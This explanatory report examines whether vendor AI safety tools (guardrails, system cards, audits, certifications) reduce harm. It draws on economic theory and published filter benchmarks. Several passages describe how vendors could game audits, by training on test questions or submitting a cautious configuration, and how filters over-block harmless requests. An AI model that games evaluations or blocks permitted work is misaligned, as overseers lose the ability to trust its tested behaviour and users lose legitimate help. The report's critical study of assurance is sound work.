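# Do vendor-supplied AI safety tools, audits and certifications reduce harm?

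## What vendors sell and what would show that it reduces harm

AI safety and assurance products are the tools, documents and services that companies use to keep AI systems from causing harm, or to convince other people that the systems are under control. For example, a bank that offers its customers a chatbot may run every message through a content filter, read the developer's report of the model's test results, track the chatbot's error rate on a dashboard, and ask the supplier for a certificate. Firms that sell these products are *vendors*. Organizations that use AI systems with customers, staff or the public, such as the bank, are *deployers*. The same vendor often sells both the model and the products used to check it.

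AI assurance, meaning any process that aims to give others justified confidence in a system, is a young and growing trade. According to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the United Kingdom had more than 524 AI assurance companies in 2024, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy. Buyers can have good commercial reasons to pay for assurance, because a regulator may want paperwork or a large customer may not sign without it. Those reasons hold whether or not the product protects a chatbot's users, so the evidence has to show that it does.

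### Four products

A *guardrail* is a filter outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. Microsoft sells one, *Foundry Safety*, to companies that build on the models in its cloud. By default, it screens both the user's prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and returns an error in place of text rated above a set severity. The company deploying the model pays for this kind of filter, sometimes by volume. *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists the basic text filter from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, at about €0.26 per 1,000 units of text, and customers can use it on rival companies' models too. The deploying company's users depend on the filter but don't control its settings.

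Developers also publish documents about what they sell. A *model card* states a model's intended use, test results and limits, and a *system card* does the same for a whole product. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's newest release as two products built on the same underlying model, with safeguards on Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A card for the model alone would omit those safeguards, which are what distinguish the two products. Anthropic writes the system card and publishes it for free, so customers pay for it only through the price of the model. Deployers use such cards to choose a supplier, and researchers and journalists often have little other information.

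An *audit dashboard* is software that displays measures of an AI system's fairness, performance, risk or compliance. The governance console in IBM's watsonx.governance tracks the quality, fairness and drift of a company's models. It raises an alert when a measure falls below a threshold and lists compliance tasks coming due. The deployer buys the dashboard for its own staff, but other people also see the output. In TechTarget's *The best AI governance tools and platforms in 2026*, the analyst Kashyap Kompella recommends a platform that staff use consistently and that lets a firm show its board, customers and regulators how it governs AI. Kompella adds that designated people remain accountable, whatever the software records.

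An *audit* examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a report. In *certification*, an outside body then formally states that the organisation or product meets a standard. Usage is not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment, and contrasts it with assurance, which also covers the process behind them. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, holds a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company seeking the certificate pays for it. Business customers rely on the result. Insurers do too, because the firm behind AIUC-1 also deals in insurance for agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

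### Who does the checking

A claim that someone "tested" or "audited" a product can describe three quite different arrangements.

In the most common arrangement, the vendor checks its own product. Its staff have better access than any outsider to the training data, failed experiments and internal logs, but their employer has an interest in launching the product. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to meet a launch date.

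Alternatively, the vendor can hire an outside firm to do the checking. The firm may have skills that the vendor lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes using outside firms for extra staff during busy periods of testing. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an auditor's independence from zero to three. Self-review gets zero, a second team inside the same company gets one, and a separate organisation that the audited company pays gets two. An auditor gets three if another party appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. They note that the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms today. Brundage and colleagues report that developers also negotiate private contracts with assessors, can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, and decide who will see the next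 model. Even an unpaid assessor therefore has a reason to please the developer if it wants to assess later models.

Some checks come from outsiders the vendor didn't hire, such as academics, journalists, campaigners and regulators. A typical example is *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of Anthropic's system card published two days after the launch. These outsiders can be as critical as the evidence warrants, but most see only what any customer sees or what the vendor chose to publish. A regulator with legal powers can demand more, so it matters whether an uninvited checker also has a right to records.

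One document can mix these arrangements. System cards mostly report the developer's own testing, but the card for Mythos 5.2 also includes a section on a report by METR, an outside evaluator. Readers therefore have to check who produced each finding and on what terms.

Independence does not fix a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the phrase "well-attested irrelevance" for what a highly independent but badly designed audit delivers.

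### A ladder of evidence

When a vendor claims that a product works, the evidence behind the claim may sit on any of five rungs:

1. The tool exists.
2. It scores well on a test.
3. People act differently because of it.
4. The AI system behaves better in use.
5. Fewer people come to harm.

Only the top rung is *outcome evidence*, meaning evidence that harm itself changed. The lower rungs are useful, but success on one does not guarantee success on the next. A chatbot with Microsoft's self-harm filter illustrates the gaps between rungs.

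**The tool exists.** A deployer can check this in a minute by running a few lines of code from Microsoft's documentation, which send a test prompt and return an error if the filter is running. What the filter blocks depends on its settings. Microsoft sorts text about self-harm into four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high), and the default filter blocks medium and high. A message from someone who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice counts as low, so it reaches the model. The filter blocks requests for instructions and fantasies or wishes about suicide, which count as medium.

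The deployer can move the threshold or turn the category off. The documentation labels the low setting "least restrictive", although it describes that setting as flagging the most content. A deployer who trusted the label would loosen the filter when trying to tighten it. Two companies can therefore truthfully report that they have a self-harm filter while giving their users very different protection.

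**It scores well on a test.** Testers collect messages, have people label them as harmful or harmless, and measure the share of harmful ones the filter catches (its *recall*) and the share of harmless ones it flags (its *false-positive rate*). The score holds for messages like those in the test. Microsoft trained and tested this filter in eight languages, warns that quality may vary in others, and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. Testing one message at a time also misses the way a conversation can become dangerous over several weeks without any single message crossing the threshold.

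Developers also acknowledge the limits of testing their own models. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

**People act differently because of it.** A model card or dashboard protects people only if someone acts on it. That person may work for the vendor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects an outside review may invest earlier in stronger safeguards, so an audit could do some good before it begins.

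This rung applies even to a filter that blocks text automatically, because the filter returns an error code and the deployer's programmers decide what the user sees next. One company shows a crisis line number and offers a human to talk to, while another shows "Something went wrong". The user may then call the number, reword the request or open a different chatbot. Evidence on this rung would come from what deployers built around the filter and what users did after a block.

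**The system behaves better in use.** Testing this claim requires measuring how often the whole chatbot gives a dangerous answer in real conversations, with and without the filter. Vendors can easily count blocked messages, but that count is a poor substitute. Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 requests for instructions in a month, and the model would have refused 980 of them anyway. The filter has then prevented at most 20 dangerous answers. The count also omits dangerous messages the filter missed and includes harmless ones it blocked by mistake.

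A real fall in dangerous answers may not reduce injuries or deaths. A determined user may find the same instructions elsewhere, and someone in distress may take the error message as another rejection. Harm could also fall by more than the number of blocked answers suggests, if the crisis number reaches people who would not have looked for it.

Testing whether the filter reduces serious harm would take a very large study, because such harm is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 100,000 suffers serious harm linked to the chatbot each year, and that the filter prevents a fifth of those cases. In a comparison of a million users with the filter and a million without, we would expect eight cases and ten, a difference that chance alone would often produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 35 million users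 in each group. Hardly any deployer has that many, so failure to find an effect on this rung would be only weak evidence that there is none.

### Compared with what?

Besides size, another obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened to a safeguard's users without it. The safeguard's effect is the difference between that and what did happen. Researchers therefore have to use a substitute, usually other companies or an earlier period, and both are poor substitutes in this market.

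Companies that don't buy these products are a poor comparison group because firms choose whether to buy. A company that pays for filters, audits and certificates probably also has a larger safety team, slower launches and managers who listen to complaints. If its customers suffer less harm, any of these could be the reason. Statisticians call this problem *selection*. Brundage and colleagues find that outside assessment among the leading developers is voluntary and concentrated in a few companies, which is when selection distorts comparisons most. Conversely, if firms buy audits because something has just gone wrong, or because their products are unusually risky, audited firms will look worse than the rest even if the audits help.

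Incident records are also distorted because they contain only what somebody noticed and was willing to report, so a company that monitors less and reports nothing would have the best record. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports of safety incidents can cause a media backlash, which gives companies a reason not to report them. Safety products also change how much a company notices. Suppose a deployer without monitoring has a chatbot that has 100 harmful conversations in a year, of which staff discover ten. If it buys a filter and a dashboard, harmful conversations might fall to 50 while staff discover 40 of them. The number of recorded incidents would quadruple even though harm had halved.

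Comparing one company before and after a purchase avoids some of this, but other things usually change too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safety overview listed changes in how the model handles dangerous requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how consistently it applies limits for users under 18. A deployer that switched to the new model and turned on a self-harm filter in the same month could not tell from its records which one was responsible for a drop in harm. The filter may also change, because AWS updates its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing them. Documents go out of date just as quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and version 5.2 followed ten weeks later.

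A deployer could get a better comparison by introducing a filter in some regions before others, in random order. It could also give every user a filter and randomly vary what they see after a block, which tests a real design choice without leaving anyone unprotected. A law requiring every firm in an industry to buy an audit removes much of the self-selection, though it doesn't solve the problem of what firms report. The vendor or deployer is usually best placed to run a randomised trial of a filter, since they control the settings and hold the logs. Outsiders would need access to the data to check the result rather than take the company's word for it.

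## Theory of why audits and certificates may succeed or fail

Sellers of AI products, like sellers of used cars, know much more than buyers about what might go wrong. A certificate could solve this problem by letting safer vendors prove that they are safer. Whether it does depends largely on how hard it is for unsafe vendors to get the same certificate.

### Hidden quality and costly signals

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this gap in knowledge can destroy a market. In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, and buyers will pay only 0.75 for it. At that price,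 owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price above zero, so no cars are sold.

If a bank can't distinguish a chatbot whose vendor spent heavily on testing from a careless rival's, it will pay the same for either, and the careful vendor can't recover the cost of the tests. Akerlof describes the same problem for people selling good used cars. He lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the remedies, and adds that whoever certifies quality must be credible. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that AI audits can also help, because their results are usually public. Customers and investors can then tell companies apart, and a company that fails can lose its reputation or money.

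This argument assumes that buyers want safety. A deployer whose users bear most of the harm may care more about price. If deployers had free, reliable information about the safety of rival chatbots and still bought the cheapest, the main problem would not be hidden quality, and certificates would not fix it.

Where buyers do care, a certificate has to be one that unsafe vendors won't also buy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out this condition using education as the example. In its model, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but employers can still use it to identify productive people if those people find it easier to acquire. If it were equally easy for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the Nobel prize shared by Akerlof,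 Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, stresses that the difference in ease must be large enough.

Some invented numbers show what "sufficiently" means. A certificate adds 40 to the value of a sale. It costs a safe firm 20 and an unsafe firm 60, because the unsafe firm has faults to repair or hide before the auditor arrives. The safe firm would gain 20 from certification and the unsafe firm would lose 20, so only the safe firm gets certified. If a lax auditor cuts the unsafe firm's cost to 30, that firm still pays more than the safe firm but gains 10, so both get certified and buyers can no longer tell them apart.

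Once buyers notice, they should stop paying the extra 40. But that may never happen if the buyer is a purchasing department that requires a certificate and doesn't ask how the vendor got it. A lax certificate may even appeal most to the worst firms, since they have the most doubts to overcome. Privacy seals on websites have raised the same worry.

A certificate that separates the two firms reduces harm only if buyers move to the safer one or the unsafe one improves. If the certificate were worth 70 instead of 40, the unsafe firm would gain 10 by spending the 60 to pass. Users benefit if that money goes on repairs, but not if it goes on consultants who tidy the records. We could distinguish these cases by testing products before and after certification. We could check the signalling argument by comparing what sound and faulty vendors spend to pass. If faulty vendors spend no more than sound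 ones, the certificate isn't working as a signal, even if customers like it.

### What a buyer can infer from a certificate

Real audits make mistakes, so a certificate shifts the odds without settling the matter. Imagine that 70% of vendors are adequate and that 95% of these pass the audit, but that 60% of the inadequate ones pass too. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that a certified vendor is adequate:

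(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.665 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 79%

The certificate raises the buyer's confidence by only nine points, from 70%. If the audit passed only 10% of inadequate vendors, the buyer's confidence would rise to about 96%. The table shows both audits applied to 1,000 vendors.

| | Lax audit | Strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate vendors that pass (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
| Inadequate vendors that pass (of 300) | 180 | 30 |
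| Share of certified vendors that are adequate | 79% | 96% |
| Share of uncertified vendors that are adequate | 23% | 11% |

Two audits can pass sound products at the same rate but differ in how often they pass bad ones. An auditor's claim that sound products nearly always pass therefore doesn't help buyers tell the two audits apart. They need to know how often bad products pass. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor's choice of threshold corresponds to a rate of false alarms or missed faults. One way to measure missed faults would be to give auditors systems with known faults and count how many they pass.

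*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) points out that if sellers buy the certification, buyers also learn something when a product has no certificate. This is a reason to let vendors pay for certification, although a small vendor may lack a certificate only because it couldn't afford one.

A certificate is weaker evidence of quality when more of the products on the market are bad. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how buyers cope with this. The 330 participants received 30 tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Some participants saw an accuracy label, which showed a high score for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a system with a high score has an 88% chance of being good when three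 of the ten are bad, 67% when six are, and 25% when nine are.

The labels helped participants avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. When nine in ten systems were bad, the labels helped less, and participants also used them less well. These results support the theory's claims about buyers. The experiment did not test its claims about sellers, because the researchers assigned the labels and no seller could try to get a better one.

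### When the audited firm pays

Competition for customers can favor lax auditors. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who are working auditors with a commercial interest in audits, report that little or nothing stops an auditor from making its audits as easy to pass as possible to win customers. Companies can then look for the auditor most likely to approve them, known in finance as *opinion shopping*. An auditor that holds itself to stricter rules than the law requires risks losing business.

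An auditor can favour a client without taking a bribe or even making a conscious decision to do so. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's fee should not depend on the verdict, but they accept that the auditor would still hope for future work. In other fields, a common warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. There are so few developers of the most advanced AI that an auditor specialising in them could hardly stay below that level.

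Reputation, by contrast, can give certifiers a reason to be accurate. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, questions the general assumption that certifiers profit from accuracy. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models when that assumption holds. A certifier stays honest if the future fees it expects to lose by giving a false pass outweigh what it gains. If those fees are worth 50 today and a vendor offers favours worth 20, the certifier refuses when discovery is certain. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected loss is only 5 and the false pass is profitable.

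In Strausz's model, discovery is certain because consumers see the product's true quality after using it. That assumption is reasonable for a filter that blocks ordinary questions, which customers notice within a day, but it fits rare and serious harm poorly, because even a company with a million users may be unable to detect such harm in its own records. Reputation therefore protects buyers least against rare and serious harm, which is where they most need an auditor.

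Strausz also finds that price competition tends to leave a single certifier, and that honest certification needs high fees because a certifier with thin profits has little to lose. However, *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) finds that, in some markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, while competition can lead to full disclosure. Concentration may therefore keep a certifier honest but also let it tell buyers less.

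The favours can be indirect. Strausz gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and allegedly received other lucrative work in exchange for favourable audits. An AI auditor that also sells advice or software to its clients faces the same temptation. Auditors can also fail buyers by saving effort. In 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease). Strausz attributes the unreliable testing mainly to cost-cutting.

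Liability can help where reputation is weak, since one injured person with a good lawyer can cost an auditor more than many mildly dissatisfied customers. But that person has to show that the auditor should have found the fault, which is difficult while the profession has no agreed procedures. Accreditation, or official recognition that a certifier is competent, adds the threat of losing the right to practise. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, already regulates who controls the auditor. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the US Congress created after Enron to oversee financial auditors. The new body could inspect audits and revoke credentials.

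Adding such layers creates a problem that Lam and colleagues call a "regress of mistrust", a phrase from the accounting scholar Michael Power. The public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and the auditor then needs auditing. The regress can end only if somebody retests some of the products, because checking the auditor's files shows whether it followed its procedure but not whether the procedure finds faults.

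A more direct remedy is to change who pays for audits. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy. They call for urgent research rather than favouring one of these options, because the evidence is limited. Insurers look promising in theory, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

The effect of payment on auditors is unusually easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign auditors to some companies, pay those auditors from a common fund and have a second team recheck the results, as economists did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. If auditors chosen by the companies passed faulty systems no more often than the assigned auditors, payment would matter less than critics of the current arrangement think.

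### When criteria become targets

Even an incorruptible auditor has to check something specific, and vendors will aim at whatever that is. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A filter's score on 500 dangerous prompts may be a fair guide to its performance on millions of others until a certificate depends on that score. The vendor can then tune the filter to those 500 prompts, which might raise its recall on the test from 80% to 98% while its recall on new prompts stays at 80%. Like a lax auditor, this kind of gaming reduces what an unsafe firm has to spend to pass.

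Firms can also improve a score by changing what the auditor measures. Erlei and colleagues cite public report cards in health care, which influenced patients' choices but also led to *risk selection*, in which providers favour patients who will make their results look better. Similarly, a chatbot vendor could submit its most cautious configuration for the audit and sell a looser one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check that the system they tested is the one in use. They also want companies to promise not to train on the test questions, and suggest adding marked items to the tests so that such training could be detected later.

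Readers can't interpret a pass without knowing what the auditor looked for, which is why Lam and colleagues insist on public criteria. They accept that companies could reverse-engineer their criteria to game an audit, though they don't consider this an immediate concern. An auditor can partly achieve both transparency and resistance to gaming by publishing the criteria and keeping the questions private, as examination boards do.

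Some criteria are less vulnerable to Goodhart's law because they are difficult to meet without doing the useful thing. If an auditor requires that users in crisis reach a human within two minutes, and checks by making unannounced calls at night, the vendor's cheapest option may be to employ enough people. A criterion works if its score still predicts performance after vendors learn about it. To check this, auditors could write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones and compare the scores. A gap that opens after publication would show that vendors were gaming the test, while equal gains on both sets would show that the target had improved the product.

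### Compliance for show

Besides gaming their scores, organisations can comply in ways that nobody scores. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on her work, explains that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, which left employers to decide what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. They wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) argues that these structures often did little to change discrimination at work, yet judges came to treat them as evidence of compliance. Employers therefore helped define what the law required of them.

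In a review of the book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec writes that this outcome is more likely when the law is ambiguous, there is no clear measure of results, and legal intermediaries interpret the rules. AI assurance meets all three conditions, because "appropriate" risk management can mean many things, hardly anyone knows the rate of harm, and a growing industry sells compliance advice. Ari Waldman has extended Edelman's argument to privacy law, including the software that vendors sell to help companies document their compliance.

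Power's *The Audit Society* describes a similar drift in auditing. Since the early 1980s, audits in Britain and North America have spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, which Power traces to political demands for accountability. Power worries that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work it controls. An auditor might confirm that an AI company has a risk committee that met four times last year, without finding out whether the committee ever changed a product. When such an audit distracts people from the harm it should have prevented, or gives the company an excuse for that harm, critics call it *audit washing*.

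However, paperwork can create real responsibilities. Lam and colleagues require a company to name a party accountable for the risk of bias, define that party's duties and prove that it carried them out before the audit. The party must also have influence over changes to the product. Even if a company creates this post only to satisfy the auditor, the person who fills it has a job to do, and colleagues know whom to tell when something goes wrong. Filling in a form may also lead a company to decide for the first time who will respond to an alarm at night.

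But routines can form around the wrong thing. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics of the original thesis with a model of the audit trail as a "formative" process, in which keeping records shapes the people who keep them. Staff who log complaints every day may become better at spotting dangerous ones, or they may only become better at logging. Much depends on the details of the post, such as whether the accountable person can delay a launch or can only sign the form.

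Records of decisions could distinguish symbolic compliance from real compliance. If compliance were symbolic, launch dates, product settings and response times would not change after certification, and the new committee would approve nearly everything. Launches that the committee stopped for good reasons, faster repairs after complaints, and practices that continued after the certificate expired would support the reply. Edelman's argument would gain support if regulators accepted a certificate as a defence without asking about harm.

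### Less careful users

Besides wasting money, a certificate or other safeguard can increase harm if people rely on it and stop taking their own precautions. This can happen even if the safeguard is honest and effective.

A safety tool can work as advertised and still increase harm if it leads staff to check less. In a hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot drafts 100,000 answers to customers, of which 200 are seriously wrong. Staff check 90% of the answers and catch every error they look at, so 20 wrong answers reach customers. The bank then buys a filter that removes half of the errors, leaving 100. Staff feel safer and check only 70% of the answers, so 30 wrong answers reach customers, 50% more than before. The filter would have reduced harm if staff had kept checking more than 80%. A certificate that leads a deployer to skip its own tests has a similar effect, but the certificate doesn't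 remove any errors first.

Certificates can also outlast the conditions that justified them. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) examines the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, under which products carry a mark of conformity with security rules. It argues that AI agents have made attackers more capable while the requirements for the mark have stayed the same, so the mark no longer reliably shows whether a product is secure. It calls such a signal "worse than none" because it moves risk to the buyers least able to see it. This is true of buyers who would otherwise have taken precautions, but those who would never have checked anything lose little by trusting the mark. Because AI systems change often, Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that lapse or go under review when the system changes materially.

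People can remain too cautious even when they know that a system is reliable. In one version of the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could see exactly which AI systems were reliable. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about a fifth of their potential earnings as a result. However, they had only 30 rounds with the systems, and bank staff who see a filter work every day for a year may behave differently.

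A deployer could test whether a certificate makes staff careless by giving two random groups the same chatbot, telling only one group about its certificate, and planting errors in the answers. If both groups catch equally many errors after several months, the certificate hasn't made staff careless. If the informed group catches fewer, the deployer would still need to compare the extra missed errors with any that certification led the vendor to fix.

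## Laboratory tests of guardrails

Guardrails are the easiest AI safety product to test, because anyone with access can send thousands of messages to one and count its mistakes. In published tests, guardrails have caught anywhere from none to all or nearly all of the harmful messages. Much of that range comes from what the testers sent and where the deployer set the guardrail's threshold.

### From message to answer

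Consider a customer who types a question into a bank's chatbot. The bank uses a *hosted* guardrail, which runs on the vendor's computers.

1. The bank's software sends the question to the guardrail before the model sees it.
2. The guardrail scores the question in each category of harm, for example 0.02 for hate and 0.70 for self-harm. Some products, including Microsoft's, return levels of severity instead.
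3. The software compares the scores with thresholds, which the bank can usually change. At a self-harm threshold of 0.8 this question passes, and at 0.6 it doesn't.
4. If the question passes, the model writes an answer. If not, the customer sees an error or whatever else the bank has prepared.
5. The guardrail scores the answer in the same way, and the software shows it or blocks it.

Lowering the score at which a filter blocks messages catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a filter scores a request for dangerous instructions 0.9, a nurse's question about overdoses 0.7 and a vaguely worded threat 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 blocks only the request for instructions, while a threshold of 0.4 blocks all three. No threshold can block both harmful messages without also blocking the nurse's question, so the vendor would have to build a filter that scores messages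 more accurately.

Deployers also choose which checks to run. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) compared these choices using Microsoft's filter and 1,250 test conversations. They work at Microsoft and at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Checking only the answers gave users the most replies that were both safe and relevant, because the model often responded safely to questions that an input check would have blocked. Users saw fewer harmful replies when both questions and answers were checked. An answer check comes too late if an AI agent acts before it replies, for example by sending a payment.

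Hu and colleagues also had a model rewrite flagged answers instead of blocking them, then ran the rewrites through the filter again. This let most of the otherwise blocked conversations continue, and the researchers counted no more harmful replies than with blocking. But some rewrites on sensitive topics left out information about where to get support. The study's two main measures, harm and relevance, did not capture this omission.

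### Why most flags can be wrong

Testers usually report a filter's recall (the share of harmful messages it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless messages it flags). Both are needed to judge a filter, because one that flags every message has perfect recall. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a comparison of filters for several kinds of media, one small model scored 80 out of 100 for safety but only 35 for usefulness because it flagged so much harmless material.

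A deployer also needs to know the filter's *precision*, which is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful. Precision depends on how common harm is. Suppose a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate screens 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

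Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same filter would have a precision of about 95%. In the bank's traffic, harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the harmless messages produces many false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the flags to be correct.

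Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* shows how much this can matter when choosing a filter. In early 2025 the firm sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones to three large, unnamed cloud platforms, with every filter at its strictest setting. The last column below applies the resulting rates to traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful.

| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked at input (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | Share of flags that would be right |
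|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 61% |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 7% |

Platform 3 blocked two more malicious prompts than Platform 2, but it also blocked 125 more harmless ones, most of them maths questions. The figure for Platform 1 is based on a single false alarm, and two more false alarms would have lowered it to 64%. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding gaps in the platforms' own filters.

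The platforms' output filters blocked only three harmful replies in total. In many cases the model had already refused, so the filters had no harmful reply to block.

### Finance, medicine and law

A bank needs a guardrail that recognises financial crime, which a general-purpose one may not look for. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 messages. The researchers collected rules from over 150 policies in eight fields, then had language models write messages that broke the rules and similar messages that didn't. They work at three universities and at Virtue AI, a company that sells guardrails. The table shows recall for some of the guardrails.

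| Guardrail | Private messaging | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% |
| OpenAI moderation (newer version) | 15% | 9% | 5% | 47% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 28% | 53% | 33% | 80% |
| IBM Granite Guardian (3B) | 82% | 86% | 74% | 90% |

Microsoft's filter detects hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it isn't malfunctioning when it misses a question about insider trading. But a bank that knew only that it had "a content filter" might not realise that such questions fall outside its scope. The result for private messaging is harder to excuse, since social media rules do cover those four subjects, although they cover others too.

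A filter's strictness also has a large effect on how much it catches. The permissive version of NVIDIA's Aegis filter caught 32% of the harmful finance messages, and the defensive version caught 61%. Newer versions of a filter can perform worse than older ones. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 83% of those messages and Llama Guard 4 caught 61%, though Llama Guard 4 did better on private messaging.

*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps using 2,275 test items about finance, medicine and law. The paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall and precision and is low if either is low. In detecting harmful questions, OpenAI's filter scored 0.5, Microsoft's 14 and the researchers' own 93. The Korean government and KakaoBank, a Korean online bank, funded the work, and several of the researchers are bank employees.

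The researchers' filter had an advantage because they had trained it on material made the same way as the test. Without that training it scored 85, about the same as WildGuard, a free filter from another research group. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, the dataset labels as harmful a question about how to place bets with several bookmakers to guarantee a profit, though the researchers say this isn't always illegal. Authors with banking experience checked the finance labels in the test, but no doctors or lawyers checked the rest.

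A filter's apparent quality can depend almost entirely on the test. Choi and colleagues also ran Microsoft's filter on public benchmarks, where it had an F1 of 81 on a set published by OpenAI and 5 on HarmBench. Microsoft and a competitor could therefore each cite an accurate score and give opposite impressions of the same filter.

### Hate speech

The poor results in finance might come from an unfair test, since the filters were built mainly to detect abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services on abusive content. Researchers at German universities and institutes ran this independent audit between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. The table compares results for a set of mostly explicit comments with those for a set of implicit hate speech, such as stereotypes that contain no slurs.

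| Service | Explicit: recall | Explicit: false positives | Implicit: recall | Implicit: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 92% | 8% | 75% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 98% | 58% | 78% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 17% | 47% | 9% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 72% | 20% | 58% | 32% |
| Perspective (which Google is closing) | 79% | 3% | 45% | 22% |

All five services missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Google's service caught the largest share of the hate in both sets but also flagged at least half of the harmless comments. In another set, which contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless messages about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400 at the threshold used, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The services also tended to flag comments that argued against hate speech.

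Better thresholds would probably have prevented some of these errors, because the services were generally better at ranking messages by hatefulness than at deciding which ones to flag. Hartmann and colleagues want vendors to give customers more guidance on setting thresholds, since customers otherwise have to guess.

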